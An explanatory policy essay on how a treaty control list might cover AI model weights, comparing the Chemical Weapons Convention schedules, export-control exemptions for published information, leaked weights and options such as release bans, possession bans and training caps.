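# Published and open-weight AI models under a treaty list of controlled weights

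## Control lists, model weights and why release cannot be undone

Arms-control treaties and export-control agreements often use a control list, which names items whose production, possession or transfer governments restrict. Such lists cover toxic chemicals, conventional weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. A control list could in principle also cover the most capable AI models by listing their weights, but no treaty in force does this. Such a treaty would face the difficulty that many developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a file once it is published.

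### Weights, fine-tuning and release

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program made of a very large number of simple units and the connections between them. The weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection. During training, a computer runs examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The weights then contain what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

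Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers, nearly all of them weights), according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At two bytes each, they take up about 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it, and making one takes more still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with input from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of the difficulty with controlling weights comes from how much less it costs to copy them than to make them.

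Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data, to suit it to a particular task or make it more useful in general. It costs a small fraction of the original training. Typical uses include legal drafting, medical note-taking and minority languages. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training with small, seemingly harmless changes that standard tests often failed to flag.

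The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers, and users send in requests and get answers back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Access varies within each category, as some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through a hosted service, and some publish training code and data along with the weights. For a control list, release happens only when the weights go up for download, so a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may run on a model that its developer has never released.

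People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This matters less for a control list than for a programmer, because the weights are enough to run and change the model.

As of late 2026, most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and DeepSeek are ahead, and the main American developers are Google, Meta and Nvidia. Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

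### What a control list does

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good example of how a treaty control list works. It sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) into three schedules. The guidelines in the *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the treaty, direct states to weigh how dangerous a chemical is against how much ordinary industry needs it.

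Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, that have a history as weapons, or the toxicity or structure to become weapons, and have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals and precursors that pose a significant risk but are not made in large commercial quantities by industry. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose a risk or have served as weapons, and that industry may make in bulk. It includes phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War that is now a raw material for plastics.

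The duties get lighter from one schedule to the next:

| Duty | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on a state's holdings | 1 tonne in total | None | None |
| Declaration of a plant | Required, except for small laboratories making under 100 g a year for research or medicine | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above 30 tonnes |
| Inspection | Every declared facility | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | Above 200 tonnes |
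| Transfer to a state outside the treaty | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, states may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. No reaction vessel at the main production facility may be larger than 100 litres. Two states that plan a transfer must give 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state. For Schedule 2, under *Part VII* of the same annex, inspectors check production records and take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. Schedule 3 relies more on paperwork. Under *Part VIII*, as FAS reproduces it, a state outside the treaty can still buy these chemicals if it certifies what they are for, who will use them and that it will not resell them.

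The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention list chemicals for declaration and inspection, but they do not define what a chemical weapon is. The convention also bans unlisted toxic chemicals intended as weapons, so using a new poison as a weapon is illegal even if the schedules omit it. A treaty that consisted only of a list of model weights would not cover any weights missing from the list.

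The entries have also changed slowly. The convention entered into force in 1997, and the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records the first amendment to the chemical list in 2019, when states added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. This may reflect how rarely new nerve agents appear more than how fast diplomats can work. But Moonshot AI released a successor to Kimi K3 within about three months, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the new download in early November. A list that named individual models would therefore need constant revision.

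### Treaties and supplier regimes

A treaty such as the Chemical Weapons Convention binds its parties under international law, governs what they make and hold at home, and subjects them to inspections. Many control lists have a weaker legal basis. In a supplier regime, states that make or sell sensitive goods agree on a common list, and each applies it through its own export law.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, is the broadest of these and covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. Its *About Us* page lists 42 participating states. Its munitions list has 22 main entries, and its dual-use list runs from special materials through computers and information security to aerospace. The states revise the lists by consensus, but each decides alone whether to allow an export. Every six months, they report to one another on arms transfers and on certain dual-use exports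 they have allowed or refused. The WTO describes the arrangement's decisions as politically binding, meaning that a state that breaks one does not violate a treaty. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* profile describes the regime as a voluntary association with no formal mechanism to enforce compliance.

For AI weights, Wassenaar's membership may be a bigger problem than its lack of enforcement. China is not among the 42 members, so a Wassenaar entry on weights would not commit the government with authority over Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. And because the members decide by consensus, any one of them, including Russia or the United States, could block the entry. A treaty could include China if China wanted to join. It would also have to cover publication inside a member's own borders, since a developer that posts weights on a public website has in effect sent them everywhere.

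### Listing a substance and listing a file

Existing control lists can already cover some AI models. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that a model may count as controlled "software" or "technology" if it has the required connection to a listed item, for example if it was specially designed for a listed weapon. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, and Brockmann says that how the multilateral standards apply to AI is open to interpretation. A treaty could avoid this problem by giving weights their own entry, but that entry would have to account for the fact that weights differ from chemicals in nearly every respect on which the chemical rules depend.

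Most of the duties in the table concern quantity. A state that ships 50 kilograms of a chemical has 50 kilograms less, and a plant that makes a tonne of it needs ingredients, vessels and storage that inspectors can compare with its declarations. Model weights have no quantity in this sense, because copying a file leaves the original intact and produces an identical copy. A one-tonne cap has no equivalent for weights, since anyone who obtains one copy can make as many more as they want.

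Border checks also help less with model weights, which cross as network traffic, than with drums of chemicals, which a customs officer can open at a port. Brockmann notes that national authorities see such intangible transfers much less easily, and that enforcement therefore relies on investigative tools such as audits with digital forensics, which mostly find a violation after it has happened.

Models are also harder to identify than chemicals. Declarations under the convention identify each chemical by its structural formula and, where one exists, a registry number, and sarin has the same formula wherever it is made. Fine-tuning a model changes the numbers in its file but can leave most of its abilities intact. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). A list entry that described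 only the original files would not cover any of these derivatives.

Before release, model weights are in some ways easier to guard than a chemical stockpile. They come from a few expensive data centres and sit on servers their owner can identify, and the owner has strong commercial reasons to protect them. Bengio and colleagues doubt that current security would hold against the most capable state attackers, but as of December 2025 they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. An inspector could therefore work with a closed-weight model's known location and responsible holder, but both are lost once a stranger has downloaded the weights.

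### What a developer gives up at release

Bengio and colleagues state flatly that releases of open-weight models are irreversible. They also describe what the developer loses, including the ability to see how people use the model. Every request to a closed-weight model passes through servers that the provider controls, so the provider can filter and log requests and notice when a customer seems to be planning something harmful. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine or rented servers, and the developer ordinarily sees none of the requests.

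The developer also loses the power to cut off anyone's access. In the summer of 2026, US export controls briefly stopped overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a closed-weight model, as Rai reports. This was possible because users abroad could only connect to the model and never had a copy of its weights. A similar order could not have recalled Kimi K3 after July. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model's page, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual misusers. It does little to stop determined misusers, who can find a copy that someone else has saved or reposted.

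Release also makes repairs unreliable. When the provider of a closed-weight model finds a flaw, it can change the system for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, so the flawed version stays in circulation. Other companies' products built on that version inherit the flaw. Users can also remove the safeguards released with the model by fine-tuning them away or deleting the code that blocks harmful uses.

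Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibits military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used the models anyway. They think such restrictions are often hard to enforce, so what people can technically do with the weights matters more than what the licence permits.

Releasing a model's weights can be justified even though it cannot be undone. Open weights let researchers who could never afford to train a leading model study one and find its faults, and they let a hospital or a law firm run a model without sending its data to anyone else. Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. But a developer who releases weights loses the chance to correct an error of judgement. If testers discover a dangerous ability a month after launch, the developer of a closed-weight model can restrict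 access the same day, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people.

The timing of a control matters far more for weights than for chemicals, and a treaty's drafters would have to settle three questions before writing any entries. The first is whether a list can cover weights only before their release, given that export-control regimes generally exempt software that is already public. The second is which capabilities earlier releases have already put beyond control, so that restricting a new model of similar ability would achieve little. The third is whether requiring developers to complete a review before releasing weights could replace a list.

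## How export-control regimes exempt published information

The main export-control regimes all exempt published information, in nearly the same words. The drafters had blueprints and computer programs in mind, but the wording fits downloadable weights well enough. A new list entry for weights would normally stop applying to a model on the day its developer published the weights, unless the entry included an exception to this exemption. Such exceptions exist for encryption software and gun-making files. The regimes differ on whether a developer may publish a controlled file.

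### The Wassenaar notes

The dual-use list in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) opens with general notes that apply to every entry. The General Technology Note controls technology that is "required" to develop, produce or use a listed item, but exempts technology "in the public domain", basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The General Software Note exempts public-domain software, as well as software that shops sell from stock to any buyer and that the buyer can install without much help from the supplier.

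Wassenaar uses "public domain" to mean technology or software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes copyrighted material, unlike in copyright law, where the term means works that nobody owns. A new engineering textbook qualifies because any reader may lend it out or explain its contents to a foreigner. The definition sets no price limit or minimum audience, and it does not depend on whether the person who made the material available had any right to do so.

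The research exemption is much less useful to a model developer. It covers work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, not work aimed mainly at a practical goal such as selling access to a model.

### The nuclear, missile, chemical and biological regimes

Three narrower supplier regimes deal with weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group, which handles chemical and biological items. The European Union merges their lists with Wassenaar's into a single annex, most recently in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003*, in force since November 2025. Categories 1 to 9 of that annex, which include the missile, chemical and biological items, repeat Wassenaar's two notes and its definition almost word for word. The missile regime and the Australia Group have equivalent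 clauses in their own lists.

Category 0 of the EU list, which covers nuclear materials, facilities and equipment, has its own technology and software notes. The technology note exempts public-domain information and basic research. The software note has no public-domain clause and exempts only the minimum machine-executable code that a buyer needs to install, run, maintain or repair an item whose export the authorities have already approved. A program in that category therefore stays on the list even if anyone can download it, though this may be an accident of drafting and probably affects few programs.

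### The two American definitions

In the United States, the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods and the State Department licenses exports of weapons (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Each department has its own definition of public information.

The Commerce Department's rule, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, treats unclassified technology or software as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and posting on a public website. The rule also lets an author send a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" that is not yet public to co-authors, reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted.

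The Commerce Department's exemption used to have a price test as well. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), a document for research universities, reproduces the old wording, which required published material to be free or cost no more than its reproduction and distribution. The current text has no such limit, so a developer could charge for a download and keep the exemption, as long as anyone could buy it.

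The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are stricter. They define the public domain by a fixed list of channels, such as bookshops, subscriptions, libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States and fundamental research at American universities. Information released in any other form counts as public domain only after the relevant government agency approves the release. The list does not include posting on a website, so a developer whose weights counted as technical data for a weapon would be unwise to upload them without first seeking approval.

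| Rules | What can be exempt | Audience | Terms | Still controlled after publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wassenaar; EU categories 1 to 9 | Technology and software | Not specified | No restriction on passing it on | Nothing |
| EU category 0 (nuclear) | Technology | Not specified | No restriction on passing it on | Software |
| US dual-use rules | Unclassified technology and software | The public | No restriction on passing it on | Some encryption software; ready-to-use gun files |
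| US arms rules | Technical data | The public | Named channels, or release with prior approval | Data released outside those channels without approval |

The American dual-use exemption is also stronger in a way that the table does not capture. Most regimes back up their lists with "catch-all" controls, which, as SIPRI explains, can cover unlisted software and technology on its way to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. Under the EU's software note, categories 1 to 9 "of this list" do not control public software. Read literally, that makes a published program an unlisted item, which a catch-all could still reach. In the United States, published software falls outside Commerce's regulations altogether, including the end-use and end-user controls that, according to Cremean, otherwise apply to unlisted American items. (A separate rule restricts what Americans may do to help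 foreign weapons programmes, whatever material they use.)

### Are weights software or technology?

Neither category fits weights well. Wassenaar defines software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so a file of weights on its own is arguably not software, though a package that includes the code to run them would be.

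Wassenaar defines technology as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, and its examples include "models, formulae, tables". Although the "models" are presumably engineering models, weights could reasonably be described as a very large table of numbers. However, the list controls only "required" technology, the portion "peculiarly responsible" for a listed item's controlled performance. A general-purpose model that can help with radar design and equally with unrelated tasks, such as preparing tax returns, does not meet that test.

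In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule's background section describes AI models as software programs, but the rule puts their weights in a new entry numbered 4E091, where the E stands for technology.

Whether weights are classed as software or technology makes no difference if they are free to download, because the public-domain definition covers both. The classification could matter for weights sold to the general public, since Wassenaar's retail exemption applies only to software. It would matter most if a treaty put weights in a new category, separate from software and technology. The existing exemptions would then not apply automatically, and the drafters would have to decide whether to add one.

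### Licences that restrict use

Whether an open-weight model meets these definitions depends on its licence. DeepSeek has released models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the files, so those weights clearly meet them. Meta's licence is a harder case because it bans military use. That ban limits what recipients may do with the weights, but Wassenaar and Commerce test only for limits on sharing the material. Recipients bound by Meta's licence may still give the weights to other people.

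Meta requires anyone who redistributes the weights to include a copy of the licence. This is a condition on dissemination, but anybody can meet it, and the sentence about copyright restrictions arguably covers it because Meta's licence rests on its copyright. A sign-up page probably doesn't defeat the exemption either, if everyone who fills it in gets the file.

The GNU Project, which promotes free software, thought that Wassenaar seemed to use "public domain" to mean something like free software, but warned that no lawyer had checked its interpretation. Free software must permit use for any purpose, so Meta's weights would not qualify as public domain under that interpretation. Wassenaar's text does not seem to support so narrow a reading.

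Weights that a developer gives only to approved researchers, on terms that forbid sharing, would clearly not qualify for the exemption. Weights that anyone may download but nobody may pass on to users in certain countries would probably not qualify either. This gives developers a strange incentive to avoid control by dropping every condition, since adding such a ban out of caution would subject the weights to it again.

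### Is publishing itself an export?

The definitions describe material that is already available. They are much less clear about a controlled file that a developer is about to upload and nobody else has.

Under EU law, exporting includes making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside the EU, as happens when someone puts a file on a public website. This definition appears in the glossary of the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021). When the Commission issued this guidance, Research Professional News' *Universities must screen data, preprints and papers on sensitive technologies* reported that universities could face penalties if their researchers' papers gave away technical details of controlled technology. On this view, an author needs a licence to publish controlled information, and the exemption protects only the people who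 pass it on afterwards. The Dutch government took the same view in a dispute over research on H5N1 bird flu.

American practice is more generous. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) included guidance on technology that "has been or will be published", and today's rule still exempts drafts intended for publication. On the usual reading, an American developer can therefore remove unclassified weights from the Commerce Department's control by publishing them.

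Under the January 2025 rule, a developer applying for a licence to send the weights of a leading closed model to one company in India would have faced a presumption of denial, yet it would have needed no licence to post the same weights publicly for the whole world.

A treaty with a European-style exemption could restrict the first release of a listed model, but not later copying. With an American-style exemption, the list would apply only to developers who wanted to keep their weights private.

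### Leaked and stolen weights

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. No control list covered LLaMA, but a listed model could leak in the same way.

A leak arguably puts weights in the public domain, because they are available, whoever posted them attached no conditions, and Wassenaar's definition does not require the poster to have permission. The opposing argument is that only someone entitled to lift a restriction can make material available "without restrictions", and Meta never lifted its terms on the leaked weights. If a leak were enough, a thief could cancel a government's control by uploading the file, and a state that stole a model would have a good reason to post it.

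The US rule only partly supports the second view. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted "malicious actors that have stolen the weights" among the people able to use closed-weight models, so theft alone did not turn a closed model into a published one. The bureau did not address whether the weights would count as published if the thief then posted them. Commerce's definition of published information excludes classified information, however widely it leaks. The State Department tried to settle the question for weapons data in 2015. It proposed that data released without authorisation would not count as public and that people who knew of the breach could not lawfully spread it further. It left that text out of the rule it issued the following year.

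The second view is better suited to a treaty, even though it would not recover the weights. Anonymous downloaders would ignore it, but cloud providers, hosting sites and large companies have licences and reputations to lose, and many would refuse to handle a model that was still controlled. The existing definitions are too ambiguous to guarantee that result, so a treaty would have to adopt this view explicitly.

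### Published files that stay under control

The older of the two American exceptions covers encryption, and Wassenaar does not require it. Wassenaar's exemption for retail software excludes information-security software, but its public-domain exemption does not, so its list does not control encryption software that anyone may pass on.

In November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's list. His executive order justified controlling encryption software because of what it can do, regardless of any information it might also convey. Under the wording COGR reproduces, such software remained controlled "even when publicly available".

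This was hard to sustain because programmers were challenging the rules in court and free encryption software was already circulating abroad. From 2000, Commerce let people post source code, the human-readable form of a program, without a licence if they sent the government its web address or a copy. The notice took a programmer a few minutes and gave government codebreakers access to the code, but officials could not use it to block the posting. In 2021 Commerce limited the notice requirement to "non-standard" cryptography, roughly meaning unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved. Under the current rule in the eCFR, published machine-executable versions are exempt from control only if the matching source code meets these conditions.

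The 2020 gun exception keeps files for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, under control even after someone posts them online, if the files are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A drawing of the same part in a published book is exempt.

Weights are more like the printer file than the book, because hardly anyone can learn much by reading them and their value comes from loading them into a machine. A government that wanted to keep controlling weights after publication could cite both exceptions. The encryption rule is also a model for a milder requirement to notify the authorities of a release without needing their permission.

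### Why regimes exempt published information

One argument for exempting published information is that controlling it achieves nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security declined to control models below its training-compute threshold on the grounds that controls would be ineffective, because the models' weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Cremean thinks many controls on AI software would be ineffective too, and believes this is why US agencies have imposed so few. The 2018 statute behind Commerce's powers also makes effectiveness a consideration. Before controlling an emerging technology, officials must consider whether controls would limit its spread, how it is developing abroad, and how controls would affect its development in the United States.

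Controlling a file after publication is futile, which is a good reason to exempt it from then on. But a control can still work on weights that have never left the developer's servers, so futility does not justify exempting the act of publishing. In the United States, the case for that exemption rests mainly on open science and free speech.

The classic statement on open science is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985 amid worries that the Soviet Union was exploiting American research. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared, as opposed to proprietary or industrial development. Under the directive, these results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires restricting federally funded research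 of this kind, the government should classify it, and unclassified research should face no limits except those in statute. Officials therefore have to decide early and openly that research is secret, which stops them from pressuring authors later.

NSDD-189 protects a university group that trains a model with a federal grant and publishes it. It offers weaker support to a company that posts the weights of a commercial model, because that looks like the industrial development the directive excludes. Commerce's definition of "published" does not distinguish between the two, so the company's weights are also exempt.

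Free expression protects companies and universities alike. A rule requiring a licence to publish invites a constitutional challenge in the United States, where courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints on speech. Whether weights are speech is a harder question. The 1996 order's reasoning about what software does would apply to them with some force, but researchers also study weights and exchange findings about them, so weights are not purely functional.

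### Published weights in the 2025 US rule

The January 2025 rule is the closest any government has come to the kind of list entry a treaty would need. Entry 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, and a note excluded any model that counted as published under § 734.7. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the exclusion as consistent with its general practice. The general rule for published information would have exempted published weights even without the note, so controlling them would have required a new exception to that rule, like those for encryption and guns.

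The note also let people train a published model further and keep the result off the list, as long as the extra training stayed below a limit. The limit was the higher of 2 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 per cent of the training compute needed to match the most capable published model. If matching that model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be 2 × 10²⁵, because a quarter would be only 10²⁵. If it took 2 × 10²⁶, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁵. Typical fine-tuning uses far less than either, so the limit would have applied only to developers who used an open model as the starting point for something close to a new one.

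The bureau explained that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also decided that "for now" the economic and social benefits of publication outweighed the risks. It said small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small firms could build products that leading developers lacked the expertise for, such as translation, and governments could examine the models for themselves. It promised to monitor for heightened risks and to consider how to respond if they emerged.

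This was a judgement about the open models of January 2025, and the bureau supported it more with examples of benefits than with measurements. By the bureau's own reasoning, a model that matched the best closed ones, or that gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, could have led it to control published weights. The bureau was less explicit about timing. A control imposed only after a dangerous model was public would come too late for that model.

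The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. AGORA's database entry, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), preserves the rule's text and marks it as defunct. The Trump administration then took a more favourable line on open weights. In August 2025, after OpenAI released two open-weight models, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios recalled that Washington had been debating a ban on such models a year earlier. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* quotes him as saying that America should offer the best open models for innovators to build on and for the country to export.

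In mid-August 2026, the eCFR text still had only two exceptions to the exemption for published information, one for encryption software and one for files used to make guns, so an American developer could publish unclassified weights of any capability without a licence from the Commerce Department.

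## How a treaty could list weights before and after release

People can train model weights, send them to one customer, post them for everyone, or run a downloaded copy. An entry on weights has to specify which of these acts it restricts. Drafters have four main options. They can keep the public-domain exemption, so that the entry covers private transfers until somebody publishes the weights. They can ban unauthorised release. They can forbid people to hold, host or run weights even after release. Or they can leave weights off the list and cap the training that produces them.

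### Describing models that nobody has trained yet

A treaty can name things that already exist. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, named the ships that its parties had to scrap and limited other warships by displacement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes both provisions in the notes to its draft treaty on AI.

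Listing models by name would do little to control release, because the models that matter most are still unreleased. Many of them have no name when the treaty is negotiated, and a developer could rename a listed model. The drafters would have to describe a class instead. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons does this by banning lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, including lasers invented after it was written.

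The obvious ways to describe a class of models are by training compute and by capability. A developer can estimate compute before training starts. Capability is closer to what worries people, but testers can only measure it once the model exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. That is a good reason to use compute in a rule about training, but a weaker one in a rule about release, when the finished model can be tested.

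Some proposals combine several measures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that the campaign group PauseAI uses compute, parameter count and whether developers expect a model to exceed GPT-4. *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament* (Li, Zhu and Lyu) proposes that regulators examine a model's weights and training records, and offers a formula that calculates a risk score as a weighted sum of factors. A score can reflect more of what makes a model dangerous than compute alone, but it also gives governments more to dispute when a model is near the threshold.

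Whatever measure the treaty uses to describe controlled weights, the description has to include weights derived from them. Otherwise, someone could take a model off the list by fine-tuning it for a day. A workable entry might cover "the weights of any model trained with more than a stated number of operations, and any weights derived from them".

### Keeping the public-domain exemption

The least ambitious entry is modelled on the existing regimes. It requires the sender to get a licence for private transfers, such as when a developer sends its weights to a foreign customer. This duty ends for everyone when the weights become public. Governments could probably agree on this more easily than on the alternatives, because many already run export controls with the same exemption.

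Where publishing needs no licence, as under the American rules, a developer can escape the control by posting the weights for everyone.

Few companies that make their money by selling access to a closed-weight model would publish its weights to avoid the treaty's controls, since their competitors would get the model as well. Publishing is more attractive to a developer that makes its money elsewhere, or to a state that wants an ally to have the weights and doesn't mind who else gets them. So the list entry would mostly restrain developers that already had commercial reasons to keep their weights private.

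### Banning release without authorisation

A release ban treats publication as a transfer to everyone. Weapons treaties already contain wording broad enough to cover this. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may not transfer chemical weapons to "anyone", and under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the nuclear-armed states may not transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". The drafters had no need to mention publication, because physical weapons cannot be downloaded. A treaty on weights could use the same wording and add that offering a file for download counts as a transfer.

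The treaty would bind states, and each state would pass a law binding whoever holds unreleased weights. The holder is usually the developer, but can also be a cloud company that stores the file or a customer with a private copy. The law would also have to cover individual employees. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that some people inside AI companies may want to release weights because they believe in unrestricted access to technology.

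The duty ends when the authority approves a release, or when the parties decide that a class of models no longer needs control. The duty could legally continue after an unauthorised release, because the treaty could still forbid reposting.

Nobody can recall copies of a model's weights, so one leak or mistaken approval is enough to defeat the ban for that model. It therefore matters what happens by default when the agency is slow to decide. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, part of an online version of the draft by Scher and colleagues, treats 30 days of silence from the international agency as approval for a medium-sized training run, unless the agency asks for more time. That is tolerable for training because the agency can still order a pause, but it would be a bad default for releases. An overworked office could approve a dangerous model by missing a deadline and be unable to undo the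 release.

Researchers disagree about whether such a ban is wise. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes keeping open release for two lower tiers of models and ending it for the top tier, on the grounds that a developer can no longer intervene once someone has downloaded the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access, on its own, moves the danger to places that are harder to see and govern, and that weights are more like encryption software than like the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

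The comparison with encryption is less convincing for weights that have never left the developer's servers. A competent programmer can write encryption software at home, but training a leading model takes a large data centre, so users may have no underground supply to turn to. If a developer in a country outside the treaty releases a substitute, they will have one, and the objection is then a serious one.

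### Banning possession after release

A possession ban would keep weights on the list after release and forbid people to hold, host or run them. Before release, the developer would need a licence to keep its own copy, much as states may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for permitted purposes. After release, the ban would apply to everyone with a copy, including hosting sites, cloud companies, hospitals and hobbyists.

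This duty lasts until the parties take the model off the list or every copy is gone, and nobody could confirm that every copy was gone. Scher and colleagues note that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities and that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Inspectors can watch workers dismantle a factory, but if they watch someone delete a file, they still don't know how many other copies that person has.

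Naming models would be more useful here than in a release ban because released models already have names, but a list of names would still not cover models derived from them.

The ban would also turn people who had obeyed the law into offenders. A hospital that built a record-keeping system on a published model might have to dismantle it if the parties listed that model a year later. The treaty would need a grace period, and probably an exception for researchers who study the model's dangers. Large companies would mostly comply, while people running copies on their own machines would be hard to find, so the ban would stop a larger share of legitimate use than of misuse. It might still be worth having for an extremely dangerous model, because removing the easy ways to run it would gain time.

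### Capping training instead

A training cap forbids training runs above a certain amount of compute and does not list any weights. The developer and whoever operates the data centre are responsible for complying. Governments have a reasonable chance of checking compliance because the largest runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The cap applies only during training, so after a lawful run the developer may sell, post or delete the weights.

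The cap does not restrict the use of models that already exist, including every model published before the treaty. It also gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in two years, and a cap set between those figures would no longer stop anyone from making it. A cap also needs a separate limit on further training, because otherwise a developer could take a published model and train it further.

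### One model under the four rules

Suppose a company in a member state has trained a model called Heron with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the treaty applies to models above 10²⁶. The company finished training before the treaty took effect, so the training cap does not make Heron illegal. In the last row of the table, Heron's developer is instead in a country outside the treaty and posts the weights from there.

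| Situation | Exemption kept | Release ban | Possession ban | Training cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heron is unreleased | The company needs a licence to send the weights abroad | The company needs a licence to send them abroad or post them | The company also needs a licence to keep them | The company may run, sell or post them |
| The company releases Heron | Control ends for everyone | Legal with approval; without it, the company is liable but the copies remain | Everyone in a member state must delete their copy | Legal; people may run Heron and train it further up to a limit |
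| Someone leaks Heron | Control arguably ends, unless the treaty excludes leaks | The leaker is liable but the copies remain | Everyone in a member state must delete their copy | No breach; the limit on further training applies |
| A developer in a non-party releases Heron | The exemption applies at once | No breach; members can only forbid reposting | People in member states may not download or run Heron | No breach; the limit on further training applies in member states |

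The leak exposes a gap in the release ban. Whoever posted Heron may be anonymous or abroad, and the company has not released anything. If the treaty only bans release, a company with careless security faces no penalty, and one that wanted to release Heron could deliberately make it easy to steal. The treaty would therefore need a minimum security standard for unreleased weights.

A release from a non-party is harder to deal with. Only the possession ban stops people in member states from using Heron, but it makes a hospital in a member state give Heron up while a criminal group in the non-party can go on running it. Members would have a better chance of stopping such a model before its developer trained it, for example by refusing to sell advanced chips to states that had not joined.

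A treaty could combine these rules. A training cap and a release ban work well together because both apply while an identifiable company holds the chips or the only copies of the weights. The cap would prevent companies from training the most worrying models, and the ban would cover finished models that are acceptable to run on a company's servers but too dangerous to release.

### The MIRI draft

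The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because it expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The draft relies on a training cap, chip monitoring and a ban on some research. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and each would have a veto over the technical body that runs it.

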